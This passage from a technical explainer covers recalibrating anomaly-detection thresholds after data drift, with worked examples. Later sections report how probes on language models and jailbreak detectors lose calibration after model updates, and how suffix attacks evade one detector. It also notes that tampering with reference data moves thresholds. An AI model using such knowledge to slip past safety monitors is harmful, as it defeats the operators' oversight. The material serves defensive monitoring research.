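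In that experiment, the stored prompts came from the same population as the test prompts. If users had started writing different prompts, the stored ones would have given the wrong threshold. In the login example, 0.9% of harmless logins in the old records occur at night, but the true share rose to 9.9% after the staff moved.

Newly verified inputs can be used to recalibrate the threshold after any drift, including a change in what counts as an anomaly, because the people who check them apply the current definition. The checking is laborious, since a false-positive target of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 confirmed normal inputs. Treating every input that raised no alarm as normal avoids this work, but it discards the highest-scoring normal inputs along with the anomalies. If the old threshold flagged 1% of normal inputs, a new threshold set to flag 1% of the remaining ones flags 1.99%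 of all normal inputs. After ten such recalibrations, the false-positive rate is 10.5%.

Unscreened traffic takes no labour but contains anomalies. Let b be their share, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. A threshold that flags a share α of all traffic satisfies

b·d + (1 − b)·f = α, so f = (α − b·d) / (1 − b)

This makes f smaller than α whenever d is larger than α. So as long as anomalies reach the threshold more often than the target rate, contamination lowers the detection rate and does not add false alarms. In the original bell-curve example with a 1% target, detection is 75% when the reference set contains no anomalies, 74% when 0.1% of its inputs are anomalies, 63% at 1%, and 20% at 5%.

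Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same overcautious thresholds on nine real datasets. The effect can reverse if anomalies score low, as they may when an attacker imitates normal behaviour. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that false alarms can then exceed the target, and that this can also happen if anomalies get into the data used to train the score.

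Deleting the highest reference scores without checking whether the inputs are anomalies is a poor fix, for the same reason as the shortcut with unflagged inputs. Bashari and colleagues found that this could push the false-positive rate well above its target. They recommend having people label only the highest-scoring reference inputs, perhaps 50, and deleting the confirmed anomalies.

Unscreened traffic is most misleading when the share of anomalies changes. Shire and Kim tested a method that measures the share of unlabelled traffic that reached the old threshold before the update, then sets the new threshold to flag the same share afterwards. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32%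 of harmful prompts. With thresholds based on stored benign prompts, the probes caught 35% to 72%.

Whatever the source, operators must protect reference data from tampering, because anyone who can alter the data can move the threshold.

### Reweighting old normal inputs

Old normal inputs can stand in for current ones if each counts in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Let p₀(x) be the density of x among old normal inputs and q₀(x) its density among current ones. The correct weight is q₀(x)/p₀(x), but an operator without new labels does not know q₀. Unlabelled traffic gives only the densities among all inputs, p(x) before the drift and q(x) after it. With η(x) for the anomaly probability of x and b for the base rate, Bayes' theorem connects the two pairs:

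p₀(x) = p(x)·(1 − η_old(x)) / (1 − b_old)

q₀(x) = q(x)·(1 − η_new(x)) / (1 − b_new)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the weight:

q₀(x)/p₀(x) = q(x)/p(x) · (1 − η_new(x))/(1 − η_old(x)) · (1 − b_old)/(1 − b_new)

The last factor is the same for every input, so it cancels when the operator computes weighted shares. Under covariate drift, P(Y | X) has not changed, so the middle factor equals 1 and the operator can use q(x)/p(x) as the weight. If P(Y | X) has changed, q(x)/p(x) works only if the middle factor is the same for every input, which the operator cannot check from unlabelled traffic.

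In the login example, the three changes that raise night logins from 980 to about 9,980 per 100,000 all give a night login a weight of 10.2 and a day login a weight of 0.91. Applying these weights to the old harmless logins therefore gives the same estimate in all three cases of how many harmless logins now come at night.

| Cause of the rise in night logins | Reweighted estimate of the share of harmless logins at night | True share |
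|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 90 staff move to the night shift | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Intrusions rise to 11.5% of all logins (label shift) | 9.2% | 0.9% |

The staff's move is concept drift, but the error is small because the probability that a night login is harmless rises only from 92% to 99%, which keeps the middle factor close to 1. Under label shift, that probability falls from 92% to 8%, and the estimate is about ten times too high. Reweighting therefore stays fairly accurate under concept drift as long as normal inputs greatly outnumber anomalies among every kind of input, both before and after the drift.

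Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, put such weights into the conformal p-value. For scores where higher means more suspicious, the formula is

p = (w(x) + total weight of reference inputs with score ≥ s) / (w(x) + total weight of all reference inputs)

Here w(x) is the new input's own weight. If all weights are equal, p is the earlier p-value. With correct weights, raising an alarm when p ≤ α keeps the average false-positive rate at or below α. Jin and Candès also show that the method works with a reference set of only normal inputs if the whole population has undergone covariate shift.

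Sometimes the weights are known, as in Jin and Candès's example of a set of normal transactions that deliberately included more women, where the sampling rates supply the weights. After drift, an operator usually has to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its predicted odds into a density ratio. Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) cites a bound by Jin and Candès on the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If every estimated weight is within a factor of 1.5 of the true one, the guaranteed limit can rise from 10% to as much as 22.5%.

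Even perfect weights reduce precision. Of 1,000 old harmless logins, about nine come at night, and after reweighting these nine carry 9.2% of the total weight. A common measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 560 here, although the evidence about suspicious logins comes from only nine records. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that this measure does not show how the weight is distributed among the high scores that matter for alarms.

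A heavily weighted input may also be impossible to flag. With 99 reference logins, a night login with a weight of 10.2 has a p-value of at least about 9%, however high its score, so it can never raise an alarm at a 1% target. An alarm would be possible only with about 1,000 reference logins. Reweighting doesn't help with kinds of input absent from the old data, such as logins from a new phone app.

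### Updating the threshold continuously

Instead of recalibrating now and then, an operator can adjust the threshold after every input. A simple rule raises it by γ(1 − α) after an alarm and lowers it by γα otherwise, where γ is a small step size. The movements balance when a share α of inputs raises alarms. Adding them up over T inputs gives

share of inputs that raised an alarm − α = (final threshold − initial threshold) / (γT)

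If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold stays within or very close to that range, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.01, the share of alarms over 100,000 inputs is within about 0.1 percentage points of α. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even if they depend on each other or drift constantly. Adaptive conformal inference uses similar feedback but adjusts the target level instead of the threshold. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), earlier work on dependent time series shows that this method's efficiency depends on the step size.

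The guarantee applies only to a long-run average, so a day with far too many alarms can offset weeks with too few. It also covers false alarms only if every input used for updating is known to be normal. On raw traffic, the rule fixes the share of all inputs that raise alarms, so a wave of attacks pushes the threshold up. If anomalies rose to 5% of traffic in the bell-curve example, a rule that held alarms at 1% would reduce detection to 20% while the number of alarms stayed the same. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes a similar point about online conformal prediction, which readjusts its threshold during a harmful shift and so gives no sign that the shift has occurred.

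Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2024), in *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences*, update the threshold more cautiously, using a confidence interval for the chosen quantile of the score stream. Their algorithm flags scores above the interval, clears scores below it and leaves scores inside it undecided. When intervals from earlier and later stretches of the stream no longer overlap, the algorithm treats this as a change in the distribution and restarts with new data. Sun and colleagues prove that, on a stream without drift, the algorithm very probably makes no mistakes and leaves a shrinking share of inputs undecided. Each change in the distribution adds a limited number of mistakes.

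The proof assumes that scores are independent, that their distribution stays constant between sudden changes, and that these changes are far enough apart to detect. Gradual drift violates the second assumption. Sun and colleagues define an anomaly as any score above a quantile that the operator must choose. With the quantile at 99%, the top 1% of scores count as anomalies even in a month without attacks, so every alarm that month would be false even if the algorithm made no mistakes under this definition.

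## Why a new threshold is enough after covariate drift

After any drift, an operator can restore the false-positive rate by resetting the threshold with a representative sample of current normal inputs. If a detector ranked inputs correctly before covariate drift, it still ranks them correctly afterwards, so a new model would not improve the ranking. Covariate drift can still multiply false alarms until the threshold is reset, and even the best possible detector may catch fewer anomalies after the drift.

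### How false alarms rise when no anomaly probability changes

With P(x) for the density of input x, η(x) for its anomaly probability and b for the base rate, as before, normal inputs and anomalies have the densities

p₀(x) = P(x)·(1 − η(x)) / (1 − b)

p₁(x) = P(x)·η(x) / b

Tasche's *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) makes the same point: the distribution of inputs and the anomaly probabilities together determine what each class looks like. Covariate drift changes P but not η, so if an input becomes w(x) times as common, its normal and anomalous cases both do. It follows that

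new false-positive rate = old rate × (average w over normal inputs that raise an alarm) / (average w over all normal inputs)

The false-positive rate stays the same only if the normal inputs that raise alarms become more common by the same average factor as normal inputs in general, with both averages taken over the old normal inputs. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* that when the normal inputs change, a rule that met a false-positive limit on the old ones may not meet it on the new ones.

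### A worked case

Take the bell-curve example again, with normal scores centred on 0, anomalies centred on 3, and a base rate of 0.1%. Let the score x be the only feature. Now suppose that suspicious-looking inputs become more common, so that the density of every input is multiplied by e^x and then rescaled to add up to 1. An input scoring 3 becomes about 2.7 times as common relative to one scoring 2. Completing the square shows what happens to each curve:

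e^x · e^(−x²/2) = e^(1/2) · e^(−(x − 1)²/2)

e^x · e^(−(x − 3)²/2) = e^(7/2) · e^(−(x − 4)²/2)

Both curves move up by 1 and keep their width. The factor in front is e^(7/2) for anomalies and e^(1/2) for normal inputs, so the odds of an anomaly in the whole population rise by a factor of e^(7/2)/e^(1/2) = e³, or about 20, and the base rate goes from 0.1% to about 2%. This happens because inputs that were already likely to be anomalies become more common, while the probability that a given input is an anomaly stays the same.

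| Situation | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million | True alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 2.326 | 1% | 75% | 9,990 | 750 | 7.0% |
| After, old threshold | 2.326 | 9.2% | 95% | 90,500 | 18,800 | 17% |
| After, set to flag 1% of normal inputs | 3.326 | 1% | 75% | 9,800 | 14,800 | 60% |
| After, set to flag 1% of all inputs | 4.10 | 0.1% | 46% | 940 | 9,060 | 91% |

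With the old threshold, true alarms rise twenty-five-fold and precision more than doubles, although the tenfold increase in total alarms looks like a malfunction. Raising the threshold to 3.326 restores the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 75%.

The last row shows the result of recalibrating on unscreened traffic, in which anomalies now make up about 2% of inputs. The false-positive rate is a tenth of its target, and the detector misses more than half of the anomalies. An operator who assumed anomalies were still as rare as before would have no reason to expect this.

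The new base rate is the average of the anomaly probability η over the new inputs, as Tasche notes in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). An operator with good estimates of η from old labelled data could therefore calculate the new base rate without new labels. Counting alarms would overestimate it, because the old threshold flags 10.9% of inputs after the drift, over five times the true base rate. Tasche also warns in the 2022 paper that estimates of η may be badly biased in the regions where the new inputs concentrate. In the example, half of the anomalies now score above 4, but a million old inputs would include only about 190 scores that high, compared with about 11,200 in a million new ones.

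Kalan and colleagues also use the old data to set the threshold. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% on the new normal inputs, the detector needs a threshold that only 0.044% of the old normal inputs would reach. Nobody knows that second percentage in advance. Their procedure uses a small current sample and a larger old one to narrow the choice of rules, and they prove that it does about as well as using the current sample alone if the old data are useless.

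### Whether the old rate is worth restoring

Recalibration loses some detections even when it works perfectly. Inputs that score between 2.326 and 3.326 have the same anomaly probabilities as before the drift, between 1.2% and 19%. Ignoring them removes about 80,700 false alarms per million inputs but also loses about 4,000 detections, roughly one for every 20 false alarms removed. These inputs are as worth investigating as before if false alarms and missed attacks each do the same harm as before. The argument for a higher threshold is that the harm has often changed. Ten times as many alarms may overwhelm the staff, or a service may have promised to interrupt no more than 1% of legitimate users.

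Drift in the other direction makes the trade-off starker. If the density is multiplied by e^(−x), both curves move down by 1 and the base rate falls to 0.005%. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate drops to 0.044% and the detection rate to 37%. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 restores the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 75%. But anomalies are now so rare that this adds only 19 detections per million inputs, along with about 9,600 false alarms, so many operators would do better to keep the old threshold.

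### Why the ranking survives

So far the example has shown that a new threshold restores the old error rates. It has not shown that no other detector would do better. Rearranging the earlier odds formula gives the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal inputs' density:

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = (1 − b)/b · η(x)/(1 − η(x))

The right-hand side rises whenever η(x) rises, so this likelihood ratio puts inputs in the same order as the anomaly probability does.

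By the Neyman-Pearson result mentioned earlier, the best rule at a given false-positive rate flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios. The proof is short. Let rule A flag every input whose ratio is at least c, and let rule B be any other rule with a false-positive rate no higher than A's. Among the inputs that only A flags, the share of all anomalies is at least c times the share of all normal inputs. Among the inputs that only B flags, it is less than c times that share, or both shares are zero. Inputs that both rules flag cancel out, so

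detection rate of A − detection rate of B ≥ c · (false-positive rate of A − false-positive rate of B) ≥ 0

Covariate drift changes P but leaves η the same, so the likelihood ratio can change only through the factor (1 − b)/b, which is the same for every input. In the worked case, the drift divides every ratio by about 20. The order of the inputs does not change, so the best rule after the drift still flags all inputs whose anomaly probability is above some cutoff. If the detector's score orders inputs by anomaly probability, that rule is a threshold on the existing score.

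The score does not have to be a probability. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that no score has a higher ROC curve than η at any false-positive rate, and they note that any strictly increasing function of η has the same curve. A reconstruction error or an uncalibrated neural network output therefore works as well as η if it ranks inputs in the same order.

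After covariate drift towards night logins, the crude day-or-night detector flagged 9.2% of harmless logins. It could not reach a 1% target because it gives every night login the same score. Its ranking is still right for a detector that uses only the time of day. The optimal rule in Scott's version of the theorem may flag a random share of the inputs exactly at the cutoff. Flagging a random 11% of night logins would give a 1% false-positive rate, but it would catch only about 11% of intrusions. Catching more at that rate would require more information, such as the staff rota.

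### Scott's wider condition

The argument needs only the order of the anomaly probabilities to survive, not their values. Scott builds a theory on this weaker requirement, under the name "covariate shift with posterior drift". The distribution of inputs may change in any way that stays within the range of the training data, and there must be a strictly increasing function φ such that, for every input,

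η_old(x) = φ(η_new(x))

The condition holds for covariate drift, where φ changes nothing, and for label shift, as noted earlier. It also holds for random labelling errors, which are common in training data. Suppose labellers miss 30% of anomalies and mark 5% of normal inputs as anomalous, at random. A model trained on their labels then learns an anomaly probability of 0.65·η(x) + 0.05. This is wrong almost everywhere, but it rises with η(x), so the model can still rank inputs correctly. The condition also holds when such changes are combined, because one increasing function applied to another is still increasing. A new threshold can therefore be enough for a detector that was trained on noisy labels and then meets covariate drift and a wave of familiar attacks.

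Scott's formal guarantee covers the rule that catches the most anomalies while flagging at most a share α of all inputs, rather than the usual target of a false-positive rate. This rule suits a team that can investigate only a limited number of alarms. In the worked case, the right threshold for that team is 4.1, which it can find using only unlabelled traffic. Setting a threshold for a false-positive target is harder because φ is unknown, so the team can't tell from unlabelled traffic how many of the inputs above a given score are normal.

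The condition is stricter than a single threshold requires. Inputs can swap ranks with others on the same side of the cutoff without changing which inputs the best rule flags. A new threshold is not enough when drift leaves some inputs that the detector should flag ranked below some that it should not, as can happen when attackers adopt ordinary behavior.

### Where the argument stops

A detector has no basis for ranking inputs of a kind that it has never seen. Scott therefore assumes that every new input falls within the range of the training data, an assumption that logins from a newly introduced phone app would violate. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split a drop in performance into three parts: more inputs that were familiar but difficult, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on inputs like these,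 which were rare or absent in training. In one of their examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Covariate drift could cause such a drop in two ways. If the cause is that Maryland has more people from groups that were in the training data but difficult to predict, reweighting the West Virginian data may help. If the cause is that Maryland has groups that were rare or missing in the training data, somebody has to collect examples of them.

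Real scores also only approximate the order of the anomaly probabilities. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can degrade any classifier that is not already the best possible. For an anomaly detector, the damage can be severe. Suppose harmless backup jobs make up 0.5% of normal inputs and all score 5 because they look unusual, while everything else follows the original bell curves. With a 1% target, the threshold is about 2.57 and the detector catches 66% of anomalies. Now suppose backup jobs rise to 5% of normal inputs and other inputs become slightly rarer in proportion. This is pure covariate drift, because a backup job's anomaly probability is still zero. To meet the 1% target, the threshold must rise above 5, where the detector catches only 2% of anomalies. A rebuilt score that put backup jobs at the bottom would catch 76%. The original score always ranked backup jobs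 wrongly, but this mattered little while they were rare.

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee the old detection rate. The worked case kept its 75% because multiplying bell curves by e^x moves both by the same distance. If drift instead multiplies the original density by e^(−(x − 1.5)²/2), inputs halfway between the two classes become relatively more common. The base rate stays at 0.1%, but normal scores are now centred on 0.75 and anomalies on 2.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the gap between the classes shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 2.1. The old threshold now has a false-positive rate of 1.3%, which few operators would notice, but its detection rate is 46%. Recalibrating to a 1% false-positive rate lowers detection to 42%, and AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.933 because of the drift. Retraining on the same features cannot help, because the score already orders every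 input correctly. Improving detection would require a new feature that separates the classes better.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, describes the same effect in medicine. If only the mix of patients changes, a model whose predicted risks matched the real ones still gives correct risks, but its false-positive rate, detection rate and AUROC generally change. They can improve as well as worsen. van Amsterdam expects this pattern mainly in prognosis, where present characteristics such as age and cholesterol help cause a future illness. In 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease, AUROC did vary more for prognostic than for diagnostic models. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak, but the mathematical point does not depend on it.

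### When the model beneath the detector changes

Shire and Kim's large November 2026 experiment tested the difference between a threshold and a ranking by updating language models but keeping the old probes and thresholds. They had set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, using a sample of 1,000 or 5,000. The main results cover 18 comparisons from 16 updates to public models, because two of the updates were tested on two datasets each. Each comparison averages over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

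Here the function that turns a prompt into a score changed, while the prompts and the judgement of which ones were harmful stayed the same, so this is not covariate drift in the strict sense. The same ranking condition still applies. If an update replaces every score s with an increasing function of s, the ROC curve does not change and a new threshold restores both error rates.

The updates came close to this. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, while the false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled in ten of them. The largest rise, described earlier, was from 1% to 15%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. One update, between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, instead cut the false-positive rate to about an eighteenth of its old value, although AUROC only slipped from 0.978 to 0.973. Detection also fell,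 from 74% to 37%, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have mistaken the update for an improvement.

Eight of the ten rises came from the nine comparisons that started from a base model and used raw prompts. The other nine comparisons mostly involved models that had already had some instruction tuning, with prompts in a chat format. Because the kind of update and the prompt format changed together, we cannot tell from the experiment which made the difference. A separate test suggests that training on safety data is one cause. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on a general instruction dataset and on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. At equal amounts of training, the safety data pushed the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, measured on a logarithmic scale. They suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves benign prompts towards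 the side of the activation space that the probe classifies as harmful.

Most of the change in false alarms followed from a simple shift and stretch of the benign scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of those scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score s with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the results reached the old threshold. In the second group of updates, across several layers of each model, this predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in 46. The prediction was less reliable where the rate had moved substantially, with 17 successes in 22 cases. The formula is an increasing function of s, so it fits the idea that updates mostly preserve the ranking. It is not proof, because two sets of scores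 can have matching means and spreads even if individual prompts have changed places.

A new threshold restored the false-positive rate in all nine comparisons of the first group. The detection rate at that threshold shows how well the ranking survived. In the comparison with the largest rise, which involved a Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the new one. On a second dataset, the same update lowered detection from 71.3% to 62.6% after the threshold was reset. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. The Mistral update therefore slightly damaged the ranking among the highest-scoring prompts, where a 1% threshold lies, but barely changed AUROC.

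A similar pattern appears in medical imaging, where a hospital may replace its scanners, update its software or use different stains. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* reports that AUROC carried over to new sites, but the balance between missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold varied substantially. Aligning the model's outputs with those from a reference set restored the intended balance without labels from the new site. However, aligning on unlabelled cases should have the same weakness as using unscreened traffic, because if the disease is more common at the new site, some of the difference in scores comes from the additional disease cases rather than the change in acquisition.

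### Checking the false-positive rate after an update

Shire and Kim also tested a way to find out whether a new threshold is needed. Their check uses the stored benign prompts that set the original threshold T. It scores them with the updated model and compares two estimates of the false-positive rate, each based on a bell curve:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check reports a problem if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked case, where the mean of the normal scores moves from 0 to 1, G would be about 9.2.

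The check was tried on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A combination counted as damaged if its real false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
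| Fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything because the ranking hardly changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures any difference between two sets of scores, raised false alarms on almost half of the harmless updates, since scores can change a great deal without many benign prompts crossing the threshold. The bell-curve estimate was no more accurate overall than counting the stored prompts above the threshold, so an operator with 1,000 stored prompts gains little from the formula.

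All of these results come from open models with at most about nine billion parameters. Because the check scores the same stored prompts each time, it can detect a change in the model but not a change in what users write, which is covariate drift in the strict sense. If users' prompts drift, G stays at 1 however many false alarms the new prompts cause.

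## When only normal behaviour changes

The most common drift is probably a change in normal behaviour. Staff move to a night shift, a service attracts new customers, or a software update changes the order of a machine's logs. Some of the new normal inputs resemble anomalies, while the anomalies themselves do not change. A new threshold still restores the false-positive rate, but the detector then misses anomalies it used to catch.

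### A worked case

Suppose the bell-curve detector again has a threshold of 2.326, and the mean normal score moves from 0 to 1 while the mean anomaly score stays at 3 and the base rate stays at 0.1%. The score x is again the only feature.

P(X) changes, since almost all inputs are normal. The share of inputs that score at least 2.326 rises from 1.1% to 9.3%. The anomaly probabilities change as well, because the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal inputs' density changes:

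before: p₁(x)/p₀(x) = e^(3x − 4.5)

after: p₁(x)/p₀(x) = e^(2x − 4)

Dividing the second by the first shows that the drift multiplies the odds of an anomaly by e^(0.5 − x). For an input that scores 3.326, the chance of an anomaly falls from 19% to 1.4%. The odds rise slightly for scores below 0.5, where normal inputs have become rarer. This is concept drift, as the move to the night shift was.

| Situation | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million | True alarms per million | Precision |
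|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 2.326 | 1% | 75% | 9,990 | 750 | 7.0% |
| After, old threshold | 2.326 | 9.2% | 75% | 92,300 | 750 | 0.8% |
| After, set to flag 1% of normal inputs | 3.326 | 1% | 37% | 9,990 | 372 | 3.6% |

The new threshold is the same as in the earlier example of covariate drift, where it brought detection back to 75%. Normal scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a reference set of normal inputs produces the same threshold and cannot be used to tell the cases apart. Under covariate drift the anomalies' scores rose too, but here only the normal scores have risen, so the gap between the two classes has narrowed from 3 standard deviations to 2, and AUROC falls from 0.983 to Φ(2/√2), about 0.921.

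Raising the threshold is still easier to justify than it was under covariate drift, when it meant ignoring inputs that were as likely as ever to be anomalous. Before the drift, inputs scoring exactly at the threshold included about 84 normal ones for every anomaly. At the same score there are now about 520. The ratio is 84 to 1 at a score of 3.24, so an operator who weighs false alarms against missed attacks as before should raise the threshold to that score, just short of 3.326. The detector would then catch 41% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1.3%.

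### What a new model can and cannot add

Retraining on the same single feature cannot recover the lost detections. The ratio e^(2x − 4) still rises with x, so the example meets Scott's wider condition and a threshold on x is still the best rule.

Retraining could even reduce detection. After retraining, a detector that learns only from normal data might score each input by its distance from the new normal mean, |x − 1|. Half of its false alarms would come from unusually low values of x, where there are almost no anomalies. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch 28% of anomalies instead of 37%.

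A second feature can help if it separates the new normal inputs from the anomalies. Suppose a measurement z has a mean of 0 among current normal inputs and δ among anomalies, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and is independent of x within each class. The best score is 2x + δz, and the gap between the classes grows from 2 standard deviations to √(4 + δ²). Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 37% to 46% with δ = 1, and returns to 75% with δ = √5 (about 2.24).

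The staff rota could serve this purpose in the login example. After 90 people moved to the night shift, the day-or-night detector caught 80% of intrusions but flagged 9.9% of harmless logins. A detector with the rota could instead raise an alarm whenever a login falls outside the account owner's shift. If staff keep to their shifts and intruders pick accounts at random, this rule catches about 74% of intrusions with no false alarms.

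Most real detectors compress many features into one score, so the features may already separate new normal inputs from anomalies even if the current score does not. In that case, retraining can help without adding a new feature.

### Jailbreak detectors and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors in a situation much like the worked case. They kept the attacks fixed and replaced curated harmless prompts with harmless prompts from real users, although this change was not a drift over time.

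The researchers compared four detectors that use a language model's internal signals with a baseline that uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The tests covered twelve families of attack and four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each combination of detector and model, the researchers set two thresholds with a target false-positive rate of 5%, one using 200 curated instructions from the Dolly dataset and the other using about 1,000 real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset.

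With the Dolly threshold, the detector MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The linear probe, the perplexity baseline and the GradSafe detector also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. With a sample of 200 prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts also gave MTK lower false-positive rates, so sample size does not explain the gap. One cause is that MTK and the probe already use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they score Dolly prompts lower than real users' prompts.

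The ToxicChat threshold brought MTK's false-positive rate on separate ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. As in the worked case, detection also fell, and on Llama-2 MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57%.

Some gaps are much larger than the average. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, the family of suffix attacks it mostly missed on Llama-2, but detected 0.2% of the SAA prompts.

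Both figures can be true because an SAA prompt outscored 91.8% of harmless prompts on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.918, but the threshold was higher than the scores of 96.8% of harmless prompts. If every SAA prompt outscored exactly 91.8% of harmless prompts, AUROC would still be 0.918 and none would be detected, and the real scores were close to this extreme.

The suffix accounts for most of the misses. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks of this kind, each with a different harmful request, and MTK detected 0.7% of them on Llama-3. When they removed the suffixes, it detected 96.9%.

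The perplexity baseline caught every prompt in the original SAA set on Llama-3, even with a threshold set for 1% false positives, because the suffixes are improbable text. A different feature can thus catch attacks that no acceptable threshold on the old score would catch. However, perplexity is a narrow feature, and the baseline detected only 23% of attacks on average across the twelve families, even with a threshold set for 5% false positives.

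### Changing the comparison examples

A detector like MTK can also change without the usual retraining, because its score depends on a bank of 1,600 example prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts these examples by distance from the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones come before each of the nearest harmless ones. An algorithm called an isolation forest gives the prompt a high score if these counts follow an unusual pattern across the layers.

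Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. They then refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. They averaged the results over three versions of the bank.

| Model | SAA detected, original examples | SAA detected, new examples | Other eleven families, original examples | Other eleven families, new examples |
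|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2% on Llama-3, so the gain on that model came from the kind of example used. But every model lost some detection of other attacks, and on Mistral the change made everything worse. A likely reason is that MTK responds to unusual patterns rather than to malice. On the three models where it mostly missed SAA, SAA attacks had fewer malicious examples near them than harmless prompts did.

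When the researchers drew new banks of examples at random and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. An operator who refreshes the examples to match new users therefore has to test each attack family again.

### How OWAD updates a detector

OWAD, the system by Han and colleagues introduced earlier, handles changes in normal data by retraining the model on a small number of newly labelled inputs. It works in four steps.

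OWAD first calibrates the detector's outputs by converting each score into the share of old normal inputs that scored lower. A score higher than 80% of old normal scores becomes 0.8. This calibration is different from resetting a threshold. The converted score never falls as the raw score rises, so the conversion preserves the ranking. It also spreads the old normal inputs evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a change easier to see.

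**Testing for a shift.** OWAD sorts the converted scores of old and new inputs into five bins and measures the difference between the two histograms with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i)·log(P(i)/Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of old and new inputs in bin i. In the worked case, each of the five bins holds 20% of the old normal inputs, but the bins hold about 3%, 7%, 12%, 21% and 56% of the new ones. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, OWAD pools the two samples, splits them at random 1,000 times, and counts how often a random split gives a divergence at least as large as the observed one. It reports a shift if the resulting p-value is below 0.05.

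**Selecting inputs to label.** If there is a shift, OWAD looks for a mixture of old and new inputs whose scores reproduce the new histogram, this time with 100 bins. It gives every input a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

mismatch with the new histogram + λ₁ · labelling cost + λ₂ · indecision

The second term favours old inputs, which people have already checked. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so it is clear which inputs to keep. OWAD also selects any new input that scores outside the old range. People then label the selected new inputs and remove the anomalies.

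**Updating the model.** OWAD trains the model on the selected inputs with a penalty for changing parameters that still matter:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ₃ · Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

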